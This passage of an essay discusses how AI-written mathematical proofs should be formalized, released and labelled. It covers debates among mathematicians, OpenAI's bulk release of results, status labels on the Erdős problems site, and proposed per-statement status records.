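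OpenAI's October release means that somebody has to compare each formal statement with its paper, for well over a hundred results at once. Chow had wanted to postpone this problem.

### Should AI-written proofs have to be formal?

AGMAI lets a company publish an unformalized proof if the company discloses that it is unformalized. In a talk, the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed a stricter rule, under which AI-generated mathematical text would not count as a proof until a proof assistant had certified it. A version in ordinary language would still be necessary. Kevin Buzzard started the forum thread of November 2025 by posting her slide.

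Riehl acknowledged that this standard was deliberately higher than the one for human authors. She argued that a human-written proof is supported by more evidence than appears on the page. Its readers can often supply missing arguments, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. The classification of finite simple groups fits her description, since none of the 96 errors found in its papers invalidated the theorem.

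Chow's first reaction was that the origin of a properly checked argument should not matter. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate human proofs from AI proofs. A committee he sat on gave a prize to the proof of Andrews and Robbins' conjecture about symmetrical stacks of cubes, even though the proof relied on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program, and Chow had to email one of the authors for a crucial missing component. He asked whether Riehl's policy would have required the committee to declare that it was not a real proof.

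Even someone who cares only about correctness can consider a stricter rule for AI fair. As with model graders, the share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on the share of submitted proofs that are correct. Suppose a referee accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of the submitted proofs are correct, about 98% of the accepted ones will be too, but that drops to about 67% if only 30% of the submitted proofs are correct. This argument supports extra checks for any source with a high error rate, including an unreliable human author, but not for an AI system that rarely presents a wrong proof.

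Chow also made the more practical objection that a burdensome rule encourages people to lie. If admitting to AI help means months of work with a proof assistant and hiding it takes no effort, most people will hide it. Jason Rute had met a doctoral student who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and did not want to admit it.

Formalization was still very slow when Chow wrote. He cited two mathematicians who had struggled for days to prove in Lean a fact too simple to need a proof in an ordinary paper. By late 2026, Mitchell Taylor and his colleagues could have a model formalize their papers after a short course in Lean. Chow's objection is now weaker in subjects that Mathlib covers well, but it still applies where the basic definitions are missing.

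Terence Tao suggested, as a compromise, that authors formalize one intricate part of a proof and support the rest in the usual way. Riehl agreed that this often makes sense and proposed formalizing the most delicate arguments. But the error in the paper on eightfolds was a wrong sign in a simple count, which an author might easily have thought too routine to formalize.

Riehl's original rule would have kept all three withdrawn papers out of the literature. It would also have excluded more than half of OpenAI's results, many of them probably correct, until somebody formalized them. It would not have excluded Aletheia's correct answers to questions other than the ones Erdős intended.

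### The case against formalizing in a hurry

A requirement to formalize everything could also produce a lot of bad code. Ten days after OpenAI's release, Jeremy Avigad, Kevin Buzzard and five other Lean experts wrote a response to calls to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They would like nearly all of mathematics to be formalized eventually, but think doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

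The main example Avigad and colleagues give is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems about packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof before the project's team had finished. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case, found this more trouble than it was worth, and decided to write its own version, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting use.

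Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so a formal version was valuable mainly for what mathematicians could do with it next, such as generalizing the result or connecting it to another field. Avigad and colleagues concluded that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," because a library that nobody can use wastes money and, they fear, could discourage people from building a better one.

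This argument is much weaker for a new proof that no human has checked. Even ugly code can establish that the theorem is true, which was the open question. Avigad and colleagues give OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as a contrasting case. They consider most of the written proof incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

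A rule that rewards companies for having some Lean code, whatever it proves, could mislead readers. A company in a hurry could formalize a corollary or a slightly different statement, and the paper's main result would still appear to be verified. AGMAI's request for a challenge file and a clear account of what has been formalized would reduce this danger if somebody checks both.

### Is a formal proof enough if nobody understands it?

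A formal proof that nobody understands can be enough to establish a theorem. Lean users certified Alpöge's result within a day, although hardly anyone could have explained why the proof worked. Requiring authors always to understand their proofs in detail would have delayed one of the best-checked results in mathematics. AGMAI avoids such delays with separate rules for papers that nobody understands yet.

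Many mathematicians nevertheless want more than a certificate of correctness. The Fields medallists consider solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Tao argued in the forum thread that people learn from failed attempts at a proof and from comparing it with earlier work, and that some of what they learn shows in their write-up. A machine-made proof can pass every test without conveying any of these lessons.

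Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding, and even of a valid proof, has changed before. No one person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take many people. The comparison is imperfect because each paper in the classification had authors who understood that paper.

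Eric Vergo also replied that people can keep and study an AI system's failed attempts, since its reasoning, code and error messages are all text. Tao had found such records valuable in his own work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, and sometimes more interesting than the final results. He suggested that authors share their prompts and conversations. Chow warned that recording every failed attempt would clutter a paper, and Niels Voss compared it to publishing one's whole search history. AGMAI's version asks for the prompts and a summarized chain of thought, which largely meets these objections.

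### Early release or a longer wait?

AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which had not wanted the work done at all, objected to how OpenAI released its results. In its statement of October 7, AHM (2026) called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that the association spoke only for its members. He thought mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but he saw great value in the results. He had no doubt that people could use the ideas in all 372 results to do new things if they came to understand them.

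The association had a point about the burden on readers, because a company that releases unchecked proofs leaves others to check them, which costs more than producing them. Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of \$100 to \$1,000 in computing per result puts the cost of producing the whole collection between \$37,000 and \$372,000. Refereeing it as thoroughly as First Proof's experts did would take about 1,100 expert-days.

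Holding the proofs back until experts had refereed them all would have put the burden on OpenAI, but the wait could have been long, and mathematicians working on the same problems would not have known that a proof might exist. Waiting became harder to defend once OpenAI announced the results on September 21. People in those fields then had reason to stop work but no proofs to build on, which is the situation Jaffe and Quinn complained about in 1993.

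Releasing proofs early with a warning is therefore reasonable if the warning is specific. OpenAI gave only a general caution about its October release. By Etingof's standard for a research group, readers should have been able to tell which papers an expert had read closely and which nobody had opened.

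## How should the status of one result be recorded?

Several public lists already label mathematical problems by status, and their maintainers have had to decide which facts about a result should get a separate label. The best-known list is Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's problems.

### Labels already in use

On Erdős Problems, "proved" means that someone has shown the answer to the question is yes. "Solved" covers problems resolved "in some other way than a proof or disproof", such as a question about the size of something. Plain "open" means that no finite computation could settle the problem. Other unsolved problems are "falsifiable" (a finite counterexample could refute them), "verifiable" (a finite example could prove them) or "decidable" (only a finite computation remains). Goldbach's conjecture would count as falsifiable, because a single even number greater than 2 that is not the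 sum of two primes would refute it.

The counts below come from Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, and describe the database on October 17, 2026.

| Status | Problems | With a solution in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 336 | 183 |
| Disproved | 139 | 97 |
| Solved in another way | 101 | 33 |
| Open | 593 | – |
| Falsifiable, verifiable or decidable | 40 | – |
| Independent of ZFC, or known only to be unprovable or irrefutable in it | 12 | – |

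Even the number of unsolved problems depends on how one groups these labels. It is 593 if only "open" counts, 633 with the next row added and 645 with the last row added. Bloom also manually colours each problem red for open or green for solved. In February 2026 the site generally showed problems in the last row in green, according to Huschenbeth's forum thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), whereas Willems counts them as unresolved. Bloom replied in the thread that the status is only a summary and "sometimes somewhat arbitrary". He considers it a matter of taste whether a problem is solved when someone has proved the statement for all sufficiently large numbers and only a finite computation remains.

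The site records the answer to a problem separately from its formalization. One field shows whether the statement has a Lean version, and the database also records whether the problem has a Lean solution. Willems found five problems with a Lean solution that the database still listed as unresolved, because contributors can record the code before anyone reviews it. But "proved" covers both a theorem whose proof people have read for decades and one whose proof appeared last week, and "open" includes problems with partial progress. Problem 143 consists of two questions about a sparse set of numbers, and it is still listed as "open" although three mathematicians have answered one of them.

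The label "open" also reflects both the state of the mathematics and what Bloom knows of it, as he notes in a disclaimer under each open problem.

Terence Tao and others maintain a companion list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions an AI system found alone, solutions it found with people, literature searches, and formalizations. It also distinguishes solutions with no known earlier proof from those for which one was later found. Readers usually have to follow the links, however, to learn who read a proof. The Erdős community also publishes advice on increasing confidence in AI-written proofs, and Tao has recommended using it on other problems.

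Each Lean statement in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository has exactly one category, such as "research open", "research solved" or "textbook". An earlier version of the repository's rules, *Ways to contribute*, included "formally solved" among these categories. By April 2026 the maintainers had moved formal proofs into a separate tag, which the later version of *Ways to contribute* describes as "independent of category". The separation makes sense because mathematicians can know a theorem long before anyone formalizes the proof. The repository's introduction, *Formal Conjectures*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as its example of a "solved" statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

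*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that 1,234 of the 2,923 solved research problems in its repository (42%) have a formal proof somewhere. The proof tag distinguishes a proof of the repository's exact statement from a Lean proof of an equivalent statement elsewhere, but it has no field for the name of whoever judged the two statements equivalent.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed different labels for public announcements. They sort results by who did the work, from "primarily human" to "essentially autonomous", and separately by significance, from level 0 (negligible novelty) to level 4 (landmark breakthrough). They put three of their own Erdős solutions at level 0 and claimed nothing above level 2 (publishable research). They also suggested "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and models had worked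 together.

These two scales would have made several announcements more restrained, since a company would have had to choose a level for its result. But neither records how anyone checked the proof. A company could label a wrong proof of a famous conjecture "essentially autonomous, level 4" until somebody found the error.

### One scale or separate fields

A single scale is quick to read and easy to sort, but it has to rank different kinds of properties against each other. The website *Problem Hunting with LLMs* has one list of review labels for AI-written solutions, including "incorrect", "technicality", "trivial", "partial" and "plausible". This list mixes how far a reader has checked a proof ("plausible") with how much the proof matters ("trivial"). Some labels also overlap, since a proof can be both partial and trivial.

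Ranking proofs on a single scale gives every reader the same order, even though their needs may differ. For example, a Lean proof whose statement nobody has compared with the paper is much less likely to contain a false step than an informal proof that three specialists have refereed, but it may prove the wrong theorem. Someone who wants to cite the theorem may prefer the refereed proof, while someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the code may prefer the Lean proof.

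Schwarz's lettered notices for papers had the same problem. An author whose proof had gaps and also relied on heuristic results would have needed two letters.

### Words and probabilities

Another weakness of verbal labels is that people can agree on one while meaning different probabilities by it. In 1951 the CIA's Sherman Kent helped to write an intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase gave him figures from 20% to 80%.

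Defining the words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but the gap was smaller when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

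Mathematicians may read such words more consistently, but no one could tell what probability OpenAI meant when it said six First Proof solutions had a "high chance" of being correct. One turned out to be wrong. If "high" meant 80%, we would expect about one error in six, but if it meant 99%, the chance of any error among the six was only about 6%.

A numerical estimate is better than a verbal label if it comes from a known method, such as Rabin's bound for probable primes or an expert check of a random sample of papers. Most proofs have no such estimate. A model's confidence in its own proof has been a poor guide to whether the proof is correct, and an author's "97%" may only reflect a strong feeling. A status record should therefore list the checks that were done so that readers can weigh them. Anyone who adds a probability should say who estimated it and how.

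### Status and dependencies

A proof is sound only if everything it uses is sound. Suppose a paper rests on 20 unchecked lemmas, each 99% likely to be right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

A paper can have about an 18% chance of being unsound even when no single lemma looks risky. If a lemma fails, the theorem may still be true, but the paper would not have proved it.

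Independence is a doubtful assumption when one model wrote all the lemmas. The model may make the same mistake about a definition in five places, or cite a false "standard fact" throughout. Without independence, we can conclude from the 99% figures only that the chance of a sound paper is between 80% and 99%. It is 80% if at most one lemma can be wrong, and 99% if the lemmas are either all correct or all wrong.

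The 82% is therefore near the pessimistic end of the range. Shared errors matter more when readers draw conclusions from a partial check. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a blind spot in the paper's subject. If it has one, each lemma has a 20% chance of being wrong, and if not, every lemma is right. Overall, each lemma is still 99% likely to be right.

| Chance that… | Independent errors | Possible blind spot |
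|---|---|---|
| all 20 lemmas are right | 82% | 95% |
| the other 15 are right, after a reader finds 5 right | 86% | 98% |
| the other 19 are right, after a reader finds 1 wrong | 83% | 1% |

If a model's errors are independent, an author who finds a wrong lemma can repair it and trust the others about as much as before. If the model may instead have a blind spot, one wrong lemma means the rest of the paper almost certainly contains another error. Real models probably fall between the two. A record should name the model that wrote each dependency, so that a reader who learns of one error knows where else to look.

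When one paper relies on another, the status of the earlier result also has to carry over. If a formal proof takes an unformalized lemma as a hypothesis, Lean has checked a conditional theorem, and it should be recorded as one. Lean's axiom reports automatically show gaps in the results a proof depends on, but ordinary papers have no such mechanism. When OpenAI's paper on Weil classes failed, someone had to notice that two other manuscripts used its construction. A result's status can also improve. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made Schoenfeld's bound unconditional, but the 1976 paper still states the assumption.

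### Three status records

Each status record should describe one statement, because a paper may contain several theorems with different support. The table records the status of three headline claims after the events described in earlier sections.

| Field | Weil classes | Lech's conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | Every Weil class on a split abelian eightfold comes from algebraic subvarieties | If $R \to S$ is a flat local map of Noetherian local rings, the multiplicity of $R$ is at most that of $S$ | If $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is not a trivial zero, then $s$ has real part $1/2$ |
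| Kind of support | Conjecture; the informal proof failed | Informal proof | Formal proof |
| Assumptions | None reported | None reported | Lean's three standard axioms |
| Dependencies | The results its proof cites; two other manuscripts used its construction | The results its proof cites | Mathlib |
| Formal statement, and who compared it with the prose | None | None for the conjecture; Kevin Buzzard reported that the code's main theorem is Corollary 5.4 | Mathlib's definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
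| Checkers run | None | None on the conjecture | Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, `con-leche`, `con-ron` |
| Human readers | None named at release; the sign error came to light within a day | None named | None reported for the whole proof; Michael Rubinstein's guide relies on 13 hypotheses it does not fully prove |
| Novelty search | None reported | None reported; open since 1960 | Open since 1859, and closely watched |
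| Version and date | Released October 6, withdrawn October 7, 2026 | OpenAI's October 2026 release, as of November 12 | Lean 4.33.1; released November 20, certified November 21, 2026 |

On October 6 the record for Weil classes would have read "informal proof", followed by "none" for the formal statement, the checkers and the named readers. Anyone planning to use the construction would have learned from this record that they might be its first careful reader, though the record would not have revealed the wrong sign.

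The paper on Lech's conjecture needs a second record, for Corollary 5.4, that gives "formal proof" as the kind of support. That record should also list which of the four questions from Xena have been answered for the code.

The record for the Riemann hypothesis is strong in nearly every row but weak in the row for human readers. Rating the result on a single scale would require deciding how much that weakness matters. It matters very little to someone who wants to apply the theorem, but a great deal to someone who hopes to learn the method.

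### What tools can fill in

A program can record the Lean version, the date, the exact formal statement, the axioms, the checkers that accepted a proof and every formal result that the proof uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* applied such checks to OpenAI's August release and found no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide` in the ten main files. A person had to judge whether each Lean statement was the conjecture in the paper's title. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization divides the work in the same way, with `comparator` verifying solutions automatically and proposed problems going through a review.

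The record should quote the problem statement in full and give the date of the page it came from, because a problem number alone can be ambiguous. Problem 872 on Bloom's site concerns a two-player game, and Erdős did not specify who moves first, which may change the answer. Problem 508 has three separate formal statements in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 problems, so "solved problem 508" would not identify which one a system had proved. Bloom has also sometimes rephrased Erdős's problems to make them easier to read.

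Even specialists find it hard to check that a formal statement matches the prose. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review everything in Formal Conjectures, yet the project has had to fix 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of 100 statements from one frozen version found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended, which is the most dangerous kind of mismatch.

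Tools can help with the comparison. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the repository, and an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often exposes a mistake in the statement. But a wrong statement may still be hard to prove or disprove, so the field should name the person who compared the two versions instead of just containing "yes". Readers then know whom to ask. The repository never changes its frozen versions, so a record that points to one will always refer to the same statement.

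Human readers have to identify themselves, and a model's approval should be listed under checkers. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read", for which an AI system wrote the proof, checked it and wrote the text. Liam Price, who has found solutions to several Erdős problems with chatbots, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proof. He acknowledges that he cannot verify the final proofs himself, so he and his collaborator Kevin Barreto look for mathematicians who can. Listing the chatbot as a reader would hide the difference between its check and a mathematician's.

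A novelty search needs both software and people. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. To the best of his knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that an AI system had fully resolved before any human. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Of 100 statements frozen as open in Formal Conjectures, 17 were later counted as solved, and the answers to three of those had already been in the literature when the set was frozen. The novelty field in the record should therefore list who searched, where and when.

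### Will anyone read the record?

One objection is that readers will skip a table with nine rows, and Bloom's site offers some evidence for this. By early December 2025, open problems there already had a large "open" label and a small disclaimer with a request that visitors do their own literature search before spending much effort on a solution. Barreto still made his announcement about problem 333 later that month, and wrote afterwards that he had now "fallen for this twice".

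The most important limitation should therefore be part of the label. "No solution known to this site" is longer than "open", but it is harder to mistake for a statement about the whole literature. Each record can begin with one line that gives the support for the main claim and the largest gap in it:

- *Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds:* conjecture; proof withdrawn October 7, 2026.
- *Lech's conjecture:* informal proof, no named readers; Lean covers only Corollary 5.4.
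- *Riemann hypothesis:* formal proof, statement vetted by experts; no complete proof in prose.

A journalist may need only that line. Someone about to spend a year building on a result has good reason to read the full record, and software can read the dependencies even if no person does. If OpenAI's papers had listed their dependencies in a standard form, a program could have flagged the two dependent manuscripts as soon as the paper on Weil classes was withdrawn.

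Authors may also skip the fields that take work, especially the statement comparison and the novelty search. Those rows should be marked "not reported" rather than omitted. Otherwise, a reader seeing a long list of successful automatic checks can easily assume that somebody did the skipped work too.
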